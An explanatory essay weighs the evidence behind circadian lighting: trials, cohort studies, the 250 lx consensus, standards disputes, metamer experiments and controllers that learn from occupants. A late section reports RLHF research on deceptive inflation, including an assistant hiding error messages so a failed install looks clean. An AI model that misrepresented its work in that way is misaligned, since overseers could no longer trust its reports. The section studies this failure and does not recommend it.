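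In *Natural Daylight During Office Hours Improves 24 h Glucose Control* by Harmsen, Habets and colleagues, the electric lighting was at an ordinary office level of 300 lux, with a melanopic EDI of 209 lx, only a little below the recommended 250 lx. The trial could be read as evidence for much brighter rooms or for windows, which would mean different purchases. Daylight differs from a lamp in brightness, spectrum and how it changes from hour to hour, and the trial varied all three at once. A controller that raised the lamps to 250 lx would meet the recommendation without reproducing the daylight condition that helped.

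The participants were also about 70 years old and already ill. *The Complex Effects of Light on Metabolism in Humans* describes a randomized study of 15 healthy people, mostly in their twenties. Fourteen hours of daytime light made no significant difference to their energy use or to their balance of fat and carbohydrate. With samples of 15 and 13, both results could easily be right, or they could differ by chance.

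A Swedish experiment suggests that daylight affects mood in ways that melanopic metrics don't measure. According to the trade publication inside.lighting (2026), researchers in Stockholm compared changing daylight with static LED light of 500 to 700 lux in a space designed to remove the view. Both conditions exceeded common melanopic thresholds. Participants' mood was better under the daylight, though most did not realize that it was daylight. If the result holds up, two rooms can both meet a melanopic specification and still differ in how people feel in them.

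### Care homes and an intensive care unit

Care home residents rarely leave the building, so they get a much larger share of their light from lamps than office workers do. Trials in care homes can also run for months. The best-known trial, *Effect of bright light and melatonin on cognitive and noncognitive function in elderly residents* (Riemersma-van der Lek, Swaab and colleagues, 2008), randomly assigned 12 Dutch care facilities to ceiling lighting of about 1,000 lux or about 300 lux through the day. The 189 residents, most of whom had dementia, took part for 15 months on average. Under the brighter light, their scores on a 30-point test of mental function declined by 0.9 points less, a real benefit but small enough that a family might not notice it. Their symptoms of depression were also about 19% lower.

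Later trials have had mixed results. *Using Wearable Sensors to Measure and Predict Personal Circadian Lighting Exposure* (Wang, 2025) cites a study by Figueiro's group in which tailored lighting improved sleep and reduced depression and agitation in people with dementia. *Ambient bright light treatment improved proxy-rated sleep but not sleep measured by actigraphy* (Hjetland, Kolberg and colleagues, 2021) reports a Norwegian trial in which, over 24 weeks, nursing home staff rated residents' sleep as better under bright ceiling light, but motion sensors on the residents' wrists recorded no improvement.

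The staff may have noticed something that the wrist sensors miss, since the sensors are poor at distinguishing sleep from lying still, or they may have expected the new lights to work. Either way, whether the trial succeeded depended on the choice of outcome. Son's basement study used questionnaires but no wrist sensors, so a similar disagreement between the two measures could have gone undetected.

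The clearest null result comes from a Dutch intensive care unit. Simons, Laheij and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic light application therapy*, randomly assigned 734 patients to either dynamic lighting, which rose to 1,700 lux of bluish-white light during the day, or standard lighting of about 300 lux. Delirium, a state of acute confusion that often comes with disrupted sleep, affected 38% of patients under the dynamic lighting and 33% of the others. The researchers stopped the trial early because it had almost no chance of showing a benefit.

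This result is hard to dismiss because the trial was by far the largest described here, its outcome was one that patients and families care about, and the change in light was big. Very ill patients keep their eyes closed for much of the day, many are sedated, and noise and nursing care wake them at night. These conditions may explain the result, but most of them were also present before the trial, when dynamic lighting looked like a reasonable way to prevent delirium. The result doesn't refute the case for daytime light for office workers, but it does show that a plausible mechanism is little guarantee of a benefit.

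### What people's sensors record

The other way to study light outside the laboratory is to measure it without changing it. Zauner (2026), in *Individual, behavioural, and environmental determinants of personal light exposure in daily life*, studied 141 people at nine sites, from Borås in Sweden to Kumasi in Ghana. Participants wore sensors at eye level for about a week and recorded their main light source each hour.

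According to Ticleanu, participants reached the recommended 250 lx in only about 24% of waking observations. *Research Question 2*, Zauner's (2026) analysis of light sources, found a typical level of about 75 lx in hours when people relied on indoor electric light, compared with about 172 lx in indoor daylight (2.3 times as high) and just over 700 lx outdoors (about 9.5 times as high).

These figures seem to support better lighting more strongly than the Lausanne trial does. Raising the melanopic light at the eye from 75 lx, typical of an electrically lit hour, to 250 lx would more than triple it, whereas the Lausanne controller increased it by 28%. Neither Benedetti and colleagues nor Son tested an increase that large, though most buildings would need one to comply.

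The same data show how much of a person's light comes from sources other than electric lighting. Indoor electric light was the main source in about 39% of the waking hours that participants labeled, indoor daylight in 40%, and outdoor daylight in 13%. If every hour had the typical light level for its source, the outdoor hours would supply about half of the melanopic light people received, and the electrically lit hours about 15%. This rough calculation exaggerates the biological importance of being outdoors, because the body's response flattens in bright light.

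In *Research Question 1*, Zauner (2026) divided up the variation in how long people spent above 250 lx while awake. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for 42% of it and day length for 9%. Most of the rest was unexplained by the model, including day-to-day differences within the same person. Sites did not differ significantly after accounting for day length. Two colleagues in the same city can therefore have quite different light histories, and one person's exposure can also vary considerably from day to day. A controller that assumes a standard occupant will often be wrong about how much light a person has already received.

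Wearable sensors could supply that missing history, though with some loss of accuracy. Most small sensors don't record a full spectrum, so Wang trained a model to estimate circadian stimulus from a sensor that clips to clothing and measures red, green and blue light. The training data came from laboratory lighting and two assisted-living facilities, with reference values from a spectrophotometer. In cross-validation, the model explained about 86% of the variation. When residents wore the sensors, their exposure differed greatly from one person to another, even within the same building. Wang also had trouble with the sensors' durability and with getting residents, who had dementia, to keep them on.

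In *light exposure and sleep architecture in real world settings*, 89 British adults wore a similar light sensor and a sleep tracker for a week. Those with longer daytime light exposure went to bed and got up earlier, and those with more regular daily light patterns had more intense deep sleep early in the night. These links could reflect people's habits rather than an effect of light. People with regular lives have regular light, and somebody who gets up at six has more daylight available than somebody who gets up at ten. Biller, Balakrishnan and Spitschan (2024) argue in *Behavioural determinants of physiologically-relevant light exposure* that treating light as an input and health as the output ignores how people's behavior shapes the light they get.

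### Light, psychiatric illness and death in UK Biobank

This problem is most serious in the largest studies. UK Biobank follows about half a million British adults, around 100,000 of whom wore a wrist monitor with a light sensor for a week. *Day and night light exposure are associated with psychiatric disorders* (Burns, Windred and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 85,000 of these records. The quarter of people with the brightest nights had about 30% higher odds of depression than the quarter with the darkest, and the quarter with the brightest days had about 20% lower odds than the quarter with the dimmest. Brighter nights were also associated with more anxiety, psychosis and self-harm.

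In *Brighter nights and darker days predict higher mortality risk* (2024), the same research group (Windred, Burns and colleagues) followed more than 88,000 people for about eight years. People with the brightest nights were about a third more likely to die in that time than those with dark nights, and people with the brightest days were about a third less likely to die than those with dim days.

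If a controller could deliver effects of that size, it would be among the best health measures an employer could buy, but there are two reasons to doubt that it could.

One explanation for a link between light and depression is reverse causation, in which the illness changes the light. Depressed people often stay at home with the curtains drawn. Suppose that light has no effect on mood, and that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are depressed. Half of the healthy people spend more than an hour outdoors each day, but only a quarter of the depressed people do. The group with bright days then contains 450 healthy people and 25 depressed ones, a depression rate of about 5%. The group with dim days contains 450 healthy people and 75 depressed ones, a rate of about 14%. Dim days appear to almost triple the risk of depression, even though brighter lamps would help nobody. Reverse causation can also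 affect the results for light at night, since people who can't sleep turn on the light.

The psychiatric study is cross-sectional, meaning that it didn't follow people over time, so it can't show whether the light exposure or the illness came first. In the mortality study, the light measurements preceded the deaths. But someone who died of heart failure in the third year may already have been too breathless to go for walks in the week of the measurement, and so have got less daylight.

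The other reason is confounding, where a third factor affects both light exposure and health. Gardeners and dog owners get bright days, but also exercise and company. Night-shift workers are exposed to light at night, but they also have irregular meals, broken sleep and, on average, less money. Researchers can adjust statistically for the factors they have recorded, and the mortality analysis did adjust for social and lifestyle factors. But a week of data and a questionnaire describe a life only roughly, so some confounding always remains. Ticleanu considers such findings promising but says they do not establish causality and should not become health claims for products.

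Wrist sensors also measure light at the wrist rather than at the eye. A sleeve can cover the sensor, and a hand under a desk lamp receives more light than the face above it. Such errors usually weaken an association, so they don't explain away the results, but they make it unwise to program a lighting system with a lux threshold taken from these cohorts.

### How far trials and cohorts agree

The trials and cohort studies mostly support brighter days. Harmsen's participants had better blood sugar in daylight, and the Dutch care residents had fewer depressive symptoms under bright ceiling lights. In UK Biobank, people with brighter days had less depression and lived longer. The evidence for dark nights comes almost entirely from cohort studies and laboratory work, because the trials changed daytime lighting.

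The cohort studies report much larger effects than the trials. The cohorts link light to differences of 20% or 30% in serious illness and death. The office trials found, at best, a 25-minute advance in melatonin timing or a one-point improvement on a sleep questionnaire, and the intensive care trial found no effect. Part of the gap may be real, because cohorts compare people whose habits have differed for decades, mostly in how much they go outdoors, whereas a trial changes some lamps for a week or two. A lifetime of daylight could improve health even if brief changes to indoor lighting do little. But confounding and reverse causation would produce the same gap, and the present data can't separate these explanations. The trials are the better guide to the effects of a lighting controller, because installing one changes the lamps but not people's habits.

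The office controller is also limited because people spend most of their waking hours away from work. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has 112 waking hours a week, and a full-time job takes up about 40 of them. The controller cannot control the light in the other 72, which include the evenings and often the brightest minutes of the day. Even during working hours, people look out of the window, turn toward their screens and go out for lunch. Son had to ask participants to wear sunglasses on the way to work and to eat indoors so that a 40 lx difference between desk lamps might have a detectable effect.

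A care home resident who spends nearly all day in two or three rooms could get most of her light from the lamps there. A mistake in their program would affect her every day, and she would not get the outdoor light that a commuter gets on the way to the station, which would reduce the effect.

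## Expert panels and lighting standards

A designer who has to program an office's lights next month can't wait for better trials. She will probably use a number from a standard, usually one that a group of specialists agreed to recommend after reading the conflicting studies. Their agreement is a kind of evidence, because specialists know things that their papers leave out, such as which results other laboratories have struggled to repeat. The strength of that evidence depends on who took part and how they reached agreement.

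### Eighteen people in Manchester

The most influential numbers come from a workshop in Manchester, England, in August 2019. Its chairs, Timothy Brown and Kenneth Wright, invited people for their qualifications and reputation, and eighteen took part. According to Brown and colleagues, the participants received the main questions beforehand, heard presentations on the first morning, and then debated and voted. When a vote didn't produce agreement, they returned to the literature and continued the discussion until they agreed.

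Their recommendations are in melanopic EDI at the eye of a seated person:

- at least 250 lx throughout the day
- at most 10 lx in the evening, starting at least three hours before bedtime
- at most 1 lx during sleep, or 10 lx if someone has to get up and see

These recommendations apply to healthy adults aged 18 to 55 who are active by day. The participants did not intend them for shift workers. Vision and safety needs take priority over the recommendations.

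When a panel votes until everyone agrees, its published recommendation doesn't show how divided it was at the start. The workshop proceedings, written up by Price, give some idea of what happened. Luc Schlangen and Brown spoke first, and their results persuaded most of the room that melanopic EDI was suitable. Partway through the presentations, Brown, who was one of the chairs and had written the main analysis under discussion, proposed melanopic EDI as the basis for the recommendations, and the chairs encouraged participants to concentrate on what the limits should be.

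Some participants still wanted a different kind of recommendation. Steven Lockley proposed keeping the ratio of melanopic EDI to lux above 0.80 by day and below 0.35 in the evening, partly because he had found thresholds hard to use with the lighting industry. Charles Czeisler worried that people would misapply a ratio on its own, as they had misapplied nutritional advice. Till Roenneberg thought that daytime guidance should depend on how much light a person had already received. The group preferred to start with the simplest step, which makes sense for printed advice. Roenneberg's suggestion is more practical for a controller with access to wearable sensors.

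Nine of the eighteen had also co-written the 2014 paper that proposed the measurement system behind melanopic EDI. Mariana Figueiro co-wrote that paper too, but neither she nor Mark Rea, who developed circadian stimulus (CS) with her, took part in the 2019 workshop. Price describes the attendees as those who accepted invitations, so Figueiro and Rea's absence doesn't prove that anyone excluded them. Without them, nobody in the room had a strong reason to defend CS, the main rival metric. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a workshop like this can rarely cover every kind of expertise or view.

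### Where 250 lx comes from

The panel based its numbers on the night-time response curves in Brown's reanalysis, putting the sleep limit near the bottom of the curves and the daytime minimum near the top. The evening limit of 10 lx is a compromise, low enough to keep the response small but high enough for ordinary activities at home. Using the same curves for daytime light assumes that people are about as sensitive by day as at night. Brown and colleagues defend this assumption for alertness by arguing that no definitive evidence shows a difference. That is a reason to use the 250 lx daytime minimum provisionally, but it gives little support for the number itself.

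The numbers also reflect what seemed achievable. In one modeling study that Brown and colleagues cite, reaching an average of 250 lux at the eye with an ordinary tunable LED took about 50% more light and energy than the visual standards required. The evening limit is easier to meet, since many warm household LEDs stay within it at about 30 lux, a typical evening level in homes.

The field studies that Brown and colleagues cite don't point to 250 lx in particular. In three office studies, workers reported or showed benefits when the average melanopic EDI rose from below 150 lx to somewhere between 170 and 290 lx. Much brighter light was not always better. In one care home study, residents slept worse under about 900 lx than under about 100 lx. In an office already lit to about 400 lx, an increase to about 750 lx seemed to stop workers' sleep from shifting earlier with the season as it normally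 would. Brown and colleagues call for research on levels far above their minimum but did not set a daytime maximum, so a controller with "at least 250 lx" as its only objective would allow the 900 lx used in the care home.

The recommendation is also unclear about duration. Suppose a worker gets 600 lx for two hours and 100 lx for the other six. She averages 225 lx and is above the 250 lx threshold for only a quarter of the workday, but those two hours may provide most of the benefit. In the Society of Light and Lighting's August 2026 position statement, Ticleanu says it is unclear how to apply a fixed threshold to light that rises above and falls below it, as daylight constantly does. Until there is evidence that a short bright period is equivalent, the society wants designers to maintain 250 lx as consistently as they reasonably can during occupied hours, especially in the morning. There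 is no direct evidence for this cautious reading either.

Price explains that the participants published when they did because they judged it riskier to ignore the existing evidence than to act on it. That judgment involves costs as well as biology, so it is easier to accept for dimming a bedroom, which costs nothing, than for relighting an office building.

### How the thresholds spread

In October 2019, two months after the workshop and well before Brown published his analysis, the CIE issued a position statement promoting high melanopic EDI by day and low melanopic EDI at night. John O'Hagan, the CIE's vice president for standards, was one of the workshop's eighteen participants. The third edition, PS 001:2024 (CIE, 2024), summarizes the workshop's recommendations for healthy young adults. It also sets out questions that researchers must answer before the recommendations can become part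 of general lighting guidance.

Ticleanu says the CIE adopted the thresholds in its technical note on the workshop and endorsed them in the 2024 statement. This is stronger than the CIE's own wording, since the technical note carries a disclaimer that the recommendations do not necessarily represent the CIE's views. The thresholds gained authority as they passed from one organization to the next. Luke Price took part in the workshop, wrote the technical note and later reviewed the Society of Light and Lighting's statement, and Ticleanu thanks him for contributing significantly to it.

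Ticleanu nonetheless writes in the society's statement that the evidence can't yet support a universal design formula, and that no product is circadian in itself, because the effect depends on who uses it, when and how. He wants occupants to be able to turn the lights down. He also warns that automated dimming could cause flicker that compliance tests don't detect, because manufacturers test lamps at full output and a controller may dim them heavily to stay below 10 lx in the evening.

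Certification schemes and standards use similar ideas. The second version of the WELL Building Standard gives the most credit to offices that provide 275 equivalent melanopic lux (a melanopic EDI of 250 lx), but requires this for only four hours a day, starting by noon. ISO/CIE's *Light and lighting* (2025), an international standard for indoor workplaces, also includes recommendations on integrative lighting, although Ticleanu still describes it as a forthcoming revision.

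### UL 24480 and a two-hour dose

In April 2019, four months before the Manchester workshop, the American safety certifier Underwriters Laboratories (UL) released a draft guideline on lighting for people who are active by day. The Illuminating Engineering Society (IES), a professional body that writes lighting standards, objected. LightNOW's *Illuminating Engineering Society Issues Position Statement on Circadian Lighting* (2019) reported that the IES wanted any recommended practice on light and health to go through the consensus process of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Both organizations had something at stake, since the IES was preparing its own document and UL was a mostly for-profit body, according to CE Pro's *IES vs. UL and the Battle Over Circadian Lighting ‘Standards’*.

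The resulting guideline, UL 24480, gives designers a choice of metrics. Its CS option calls for a CS of at least 0.30 for two hours during the day and no more than 0.10 by 8 p.m., according to a critique by Schlangen, Belgers and colleagues. Both levels are laxer than the Manchester thresholds, and the durations differ even more. The table compares total daytime light, assuming that the Manchester recommendation covers an eight-hour working day and using Khanh and colleagues' conversion from CS to melanopic EDI.

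| Guidance | Melanopic EDI | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester workshop | 250 lx | 8 hours | 2,000 lx-hours |
| WELL, highest level | 250 lx | 4 hours | 1,000 lx-hours |
| UL 24480, CS option | about 180 lx | 2 hours | about 360 lx-hours |

If the benefit depends on total light over the day, an office that follows UL 24480 provides less than a fifth of the light that the Manchester recommendation calls for. If most of the benefit comes from a couple of hours in the morning, the same office may provide nearly as much benefit and use much less electricity. For a controller, this question matters far more than the choice between melanopic EDI and the current version of circadian light.

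### The dispute over RP-46

The IES published RP-46, *Supporting the Physiological and Behavioral Effects of Lighting in Interior Daytime Environments*, in October 2023. It covers white light in daytime interiors such as offices and schools. A December 2025 revision adds exposure recommendations expressed in melanopic EDI.

Two months before the first version came out, Randy Reid published *RP-46*, a long attack on it, in EdisonReport. He charged that the committee had endorsed melanopic EDI alone and shut out CS. The committee's chair, George Brainard, and vice-chair, Steven Lockley, had both taken part in the Manchester workshop. By Reid's account, they did not accept Figueiro's offer to write a more balanced section on metrics and had her work on the references instead, and she eventually resigned. Reid also reviewed 138 public comments on the draft and found that the committee had accepted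 four, including a typo correction.

Reid also raised possible financial interests. He noted that Brainard and Lockley had served as expert witnesses and that Lockley advised an institute that promotes blue-enriched light, but wrote that he did not know whether any member stood to gain. He relied partly on unnamed sources, and the committee's leaders declined to comment. His own outlet, EdisonReport, had ties to the other side. It disclosed in an editor's note that Figueiro's research center writes a regular column for a magazine EdisonReport owns, and that Reid moderates a discussion series the center co-produces. Reid praised UL's process as more open, relying partly on Rea's account.

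The IES had described its committee very differently in 2019. It said in Lighting Design & Specification's *IES Releases Position on UL RP 24480 Regarding Light and Circadian Entrainment* that the members held differing views and met ANSI's requirement for balance. Reid accepts that the IES followed the letter of the rules. Both accounts could be largely true, because ANSI's requirement concerns categories of interest, such as specifiers, academics and regulators. A committee can have the right mix and still consist mostly of people who prefer one metric.

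If Reid is right about the process, the committee's preference for melanopic EDI adds little to the scientific case for that metric, though this wouldn't show that CS is better. Reid also relays the CS researchers' practical argument that moving a lamp 30% closer to the user cancels the advantage of a 6,500 K source over a 3,500 K one. This is plausible, since a small lamp at 70% of the original distance delivers about twice as much light to the eye.

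### Moore-Ede's criticism and his survey

In February 2026 Martin Moore-Ede, a circadian scientist formerly at Harvard Medical School, criticized RP-46 for a different reason. According to Inside Lighting's *Lighting People Remain Divided Over Human-Centric Lighting* (2026), he argued that it recommends too little daytime light. He thinks people need more light to give their daily rhythms a large amplitude than to keep the clock on time, so offices should have brighter, bluer light by day. He accused the IES of reading the research selectively and questioned its motives.

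The IES replied that RP-46 covers daytime interiors and was never meant to optimize people's rhythms over 24 hours. It said that scientists have not agreed on what optimal circadian lighting would be, and that people vary considerably in their sensitivity. It added that Moore-Ede had not submitted comments during the public review, which is a fair procedural point but doesn't affect whether he is right about the light. On the science, the two sides are partly addressing different questions, because Moore-Ede wants a standard for the best level and the IES wrote one for an acceptable level.

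Moore-Ede supported his case with a survey of researchers, reported in *Lights should support circadian rhythms* (Moore-Ede, Blask and colleagues, 2023). His team emailed 2,142 scientists who had each published at least four papers on light and circadian rhythms, and 248 of them (about 12%) completed the survey. Moore-Ede's team had written 40 statements and counted a statement as a consensus if two-thirds of respondents supported it. Twenty-five statements met that threshold.

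The results support Moore-Ede more on brightness than on color. About 75% of respondents saw good evidence that brighter indoor light by day improves alertness, and 71% that it strengthens circadian rhythms. Support for increasing the blue content of daytime light was lower, at 63% for setting the body clock and 47% for sleep, so neither statement passed. Moore-Ede says RP-46 undervalues blue-enriched daytime light, but by his own criterion the field had not reached consensus on it. Yet 86% favored the widespread introduction of lighting that changes both brightness and blue content between day and night. They may have been thinking mainly of the evening, since the statements about blue light in the evening did pass.

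The survey avoids one weakness of the Manchester workshop because respondents answered separately, with no chair to steer them. But those who replied may care more about circadian lighting than those who didn't, and 145 of the 248 had done no research on humans. The IES objected that the questions were broad and that the survey left out specialists in vision and clinical practice. Respondents also didn't have to review the evidence before answering. Even the paper reporting the results cites the large Dutch intensive care trial as showing that lighting reduces delirium, although that trial found no benefit.

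Moore-Ede has a commercial interest too, which the paper discloses. Until April 2022 he ran a company that sold circadian lighting. Korrus, a lighting company, then acquired that company's patents, paid part of the survey's costs and has since paid Moore-Ede. The paper states that Korrus had no role in the survey's design or analysis. Three of the paper's five authors also answered the survey.

### How much weight the agreement deserves

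Nearly everyone in these disputes accepts that people should have bright days and dark nights. Reid says the developers of both metrics agree. In Moore-Ede's survey, 95% of respondents saw good evidence that regular daylight strengthens circadian rhythms, and 91% saw good evidence that brighter indoor light at night disrupts them. The CIE also backs a public campaign with the same message. The campaign grew out of a 2024 meeting of 21 scientists in Germany, and the 2026 public-health brief by Piper and colleagues comes from the same effort.

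Agreement between the rival camps is better evidence than agreement within either one. Supporters of CS and melanopic EDI have spent years looking for mistakes in each other's work, and either side would have gained from showing that the other was wrong about something so basic. But the people who agree all study light or sell it, and they may overestimate how much it matters compared with noise, workload or a long commute. They also agree only on the direction of the effect. Even if brighter days are better, the field trials leave it quite possible that brighter office lamps help too little for most workers to notice.

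The parties still disagree about how much light people need by day, for how long, whether it should be bluer, which metric to use and whether a standard should aim for the best level or a tolerable one. On these points, the number of organizations that endorse a figure is a poor guide to whether it is right. Suppose a designer thinks experts are three times as likely to endorse 250 lx if it is about right as if it isn't. The Manchester workshop's recommendation should then triple her odds that it is about right. If she counts the statements from the CIE and the Society of Light and Lighting as two more independent endorsements, she will multiply her odds by 27. But both organizations took the number from the workshop, and some of the same people helped to write the documents, so the correct factor is not much more than three.

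## What occupants can and cannot tell a controller

Expert panels recommend light for an average person, but a controller can also get information from the people in its own building, who can press a switch, answer a survey or rate the lighting on a phone. They are the best authority on whether a lamp feels glaring, a room looks too blue or the lighting is unpleasant, and no instrument can show that they are wrong. They also know best how sleepy they feel, although people can feel alert and still react slowly.

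An occupant can't feel her melatonin level, the time on her body clock or a small change in her risk of illness ten years from now. How much this limits a controller depends on whether light can substantially affect her body without changing anything she notices. Researchers have tested this with metamers, lights that have different spectra but look alike.

### Lights that look the same

Two lights look the same if each of the three types of cone responds equally to both. A display with five adjustable LED colors can keep the three cone signals constant while raising or lowering the melanopsin signal.

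Allen, Hazelhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting metamerism to regulate the impact of a visual display*, built such a display and had 11 healthy people watch movies on it from six to eleven in the evening. Each person came twice, once for a high melanopic setting and once for a low one, in random order. Both settings gave about 74 lux, but the melanopic EDI was about 70 lux at the high setting and 22 lux at the low one. Participants gave a saliva sample and rated their sleepiness every half hour.

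Participants reported no significant difference in color or glare between the settings. Melatonin and sleepiness rose through the evening, as they normally do, and both rose more at the low setting. These differences appeared only in the last third of the five hours, as Blume, Niedernhuber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Melatonin suppression does not automatically alter sleepiness, vigilance, sensory processing, or sleep*.

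Souman, Borra and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral tuning of white light allows for strong reduction in melatonin suppression*, compared versions of white light at an ordinary room level. In one, they reduced the power between 450 and 500 nanometers, where melanopsin is most sensitive, and added power at shorter wavelengths to keep the light white, because filtering out blue light alone turns a lamp yellow. Fifteen people spent three hours under each version, from two hours before their usual bedtime to one hour after it, and another evening in dim light below 5 lux.

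Both white lights gave 175 lux at the same color temperature. The one with full power in the critical band had a melanopic EDI of 171 lx and suppressed melatonin by almost 50% compared with dim light. The other had a melanopic EDI of 49 lx and did not suppress melatonin, although it was more than 35 times as bright as the dim light. Alertness did not differ significantly between the three evenings, so a person could lose almost half her evening melatonin without feeling more awake.

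Lamps with a gap in the cyan may not reduce melatonin suppression during short visits to a room. LEDs Magazine's *Worry about the amount of light at night* (2019) describes a Lighting Research Center test in which short exposures to these lamps suppressed melatonin about as much as conventional lamps did.

Metamers are also harder to use in a room than on a screen. *Optimising metameric spectra for integrative lighting to modulate the circadian system* describes light fittings that mix several kinds of LED and can change their spectrum as they run. But room light falls on skin, food and paper, and two whites that match on a bare wall can make those things look different. The color rendering index measures how naturally a light shows colors, with a maximum of 100. The two matched screen lights that Blume and colleagues used scored 7 and −112. That hardly matters for someone looking at a screen,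 but people eating under such light would notice that their food looked unnatural.

### Feeling awake and being awake

The metamer experiments gave mixed results on whether people feel the change. Blume and colleagues exposed 29 people to each screen light for an hour, ending 50 minutes before bedtime. Both lights were about 60 lux, but their melanopic EDIs were 123 and 59 lx. The higher setting reduced melatonin by about 14% on average, though seven people showed the reverse. Participants found it slightly brighter, but no less pleasant and no more glaring. They felt just as sleepy, reacted just as fast and slept just as well.

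In that experiment, people who reported no effect on their sleepiness or sleep would have been right. A controller that tracked melatonin would have recorded a harm that the scalp electrodes did not detect. When occupants' reports conflict with a hormone measurement, the hormone may be the worse proxy for wellbeing.

A longer exposure had more effect. Schöllhorn, Stefani and colleagues (*Melanopic irradiance defines the impact of evening display light on sleep latency*, 2023) assigned 72 young men to one of four brightness levels, from dim light to a bright computer screen. Each man spent three and a half hours under a high melanopic setting on one evening and a matched low one on another. At every brightness level, the men had more melatonin and felt sleepier under the low setting. At three of the four levels, their melatonin also began to rise about half an hour earlier. The men fell asleep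 significantly faster after the low setting only at the brightest level. Stefani, Schöllhorn and Cajochen (*Melanopic Irradiance of Metameric Display Light in the Evening*) report that such light also affects sleepiness as measured from brain waves.

Between the weakest and strongest settings, melanopic EDIs of about 5 and 150 lx, the rise in melatonin moved about an hour later and people took about 50% longer to fall asleep, but how alert they felt showed no such trend. Schöllhorn and colleagues suggest that differences between people before the light came on could have hidden a trend, and that what people think may influence how alert they feel. Even if people can sense that one evening's light is more stimulating than another's, a controller can't work out the dose from their ratings.

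In *The effect of pre-sleep lighting on melatonin, sleep and alertness*, Gou, Gou and colleagues (2025) divided 24 people among four light levels in an enclosed cabin simulating crew quarters. Each group spent three hours under its light before bed on three days. The group at a melanopic EDI of 200 lx did better on objective measures of alertness than the groups at 10, 20 and 40 lx, but felt less alert. Their body clocks also shifted later. A controller that relied on their ratings would treat bright evening light as making people drowsy.

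The study needs repeating because it had only about six people per light, and each group may have used the rating scale differently. The group under the brightest light also slept more efficiently, which would be unexpected if evening light simply harmed sleep.

### Alerting light that people dislike

Daytime ratings can conflict even when they come from the same person. Gagné, Turgeon and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the effects of blue-enriched white light on cognitive performance*, had 30 young adults spend 50 minutes in each of two similar windowless offices, on different days. One office had 3,500 K fluorescent tubes and the other had 5,000 K LEDs. Both gave about 340 lux at the eye, but the melanopic EDI was 159 lx under the tubes and 263 lx under the LEDs, just above the recommended daytime minimum.

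Sleepiness fell significantly under the LEDs, by about 0.6 points on a nine-point scale, but the 0.3-point fall under the fluorescent tubes was not significant. Concentration improved equally in both rooms. The participants preferred the fluorescent room and found the LED light too blue. They rated the LED room 52 and the fluorescent room 71 on a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant).

Gagné and colleagues conclude that light meeting the recommendation improves felt alertness. Their data support this only weakly, because sleepiness falling significantly in one room and by less in the other does not show that the rooms differed. By the end of the session, average sleepiness was about 3.9 in both rooms. There is stronger evidence that occupants disliked the recommended light. A controller trained on comfort ratings would therefore move away from that light, while one trained on how much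 sleepiness fell would move toward it.

Expectation complicates both kinds of rating. Participants knew the purpose of the study, and although nobody told them which room had the blue-enriched light, they could probably guess. Someone who has heard that blue light is energizing may feel energized by it. The order of the rooms also affected ratings, and people who started in the LED room tended to rate the fluorescent room as more pleasant than people who started in the fluorescent room did. Well-matched metamers avoid much of this problem, because people can't form different expectations about lights they can't tell apart.

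People also get used to lighting, and 50 minutes is too short to show how their opinion would change. Gagné and colleagues cite an office study by Viola and colleagues in which workers spent a month under very blue 17,000 K light and reported better mood and less eye discomfort than under conventional lamps. People may therefore undervalue a useful daytime light at first. They could also stop noticing a harmful evening light. A living room that seems harsh in the first week may seem normal by the fourth, even if the light still affects the body clock as much.

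### What a switch press reveals

For ordinary lighting, learning from occupants can work well. Park, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) tested a controller called LightLearn in five offices for eight weeks. It used reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and comes to favor those that earn a higher numerical reward. LightLearn learned each occupant's behavior and the conditions in the room, and set its control levels to suit that person. Occupants said the lighting was slightly better than before. LightLearn also balanced comfort against energy use, which control by a fixed schedule or by occupancy alone did not.

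Park and colleagues chose a problem that suits this kind of learning. When a man finds his office too dark to read in and turns up the light, he gives the controller nearly all the information it needs. His adjustments are much less informative if the aim is to support his body clock. He may dim the lamps at three in the afternoon because of a headache or a reflection on his screen, and neither is related to how much light his body clock needs.

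A lack of presses is even less informative, because occupants will never press the switch over a change in spectrum that they can't see. Software that treats a lack of presses as approval would rate all such spectra as equally acceptable, so it could pick whichever one scores best on its metric.

### Learning from people who see only part of what happens

AI researchers have studied a more general form of this problem. Developers train many chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze what happens when the people judging can't see everything the system did. In their model, a person sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges by the value she expects given that belief. In the simplest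 case, the system learns this quantity:

apparent value of s = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Here s is what happened, O(s) is the part the person sees, and B is the probability she then gives to each possible course of events, s′. G is the true value to her of a course of events. Training raises the apparent value, which can differ from the true value, G(s).

Lang and colleagues prove that if no behavior both looks best and is best, the trained system must go wrong in at least one of two ways, neither of which requires an intention to deceive. In deceptive inflation, the system does things that people overrate, and so looks better than it is. In overjustification, it corrects people's tendency to underrate it, but sacrifices real value to do so. In their examples, an assistant that installs software may hide error messages so that a failed installation looks clean, or fill the screen with unwanted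 detail to prove that it did the work.

Both can happen in a living room. Suppose a controller has three evening settings and learns from ratings the residents give just before bed. Suppose also that the residents don't expect light to affect their sleep.

| Setting | Comfort that evening | Real cost to sleep | Rating at bedtime | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Medium | 7 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
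| Bright | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The medium setting is best for the residents, but the controller learns to choose the bright one. The residents have all answered honestly, and collecting more ratings would only make the controller more confident in its choice. The next morning they are tired and blame work. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) states that this problem, deceptive inflation, can make a worse policy look best only if the extra error in its favor is larger than the true value it loses. Here, moving from medium to bright loses two points of true value but adds three points of overrating.

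Occupants' ratings can favor the more stimulating light. In *Non-Visual Effects of Light on Melatonin, Alertness and Cognitive Performance*, Chellappa, Steiner and colleagues (2011) exposed 16 young men to different lamps at 40 lux for two hours in the evening. The bluish 6,500 K lamp suppressed melatonin the most, and the men also reported better alertness, wellbeing and visual comfort under it.

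The disputed part of the example is how much the bright setting harms sleep. If Rea and colleagues are right that ordinary home lighting doesn't suppress melatonin within three hours, the harm may be close to zero, and the bright setting would be the right choice. The residents would give the same ratings whether or not Rea and colleagues are right, so the ratings can't be used to resolve the dispute.

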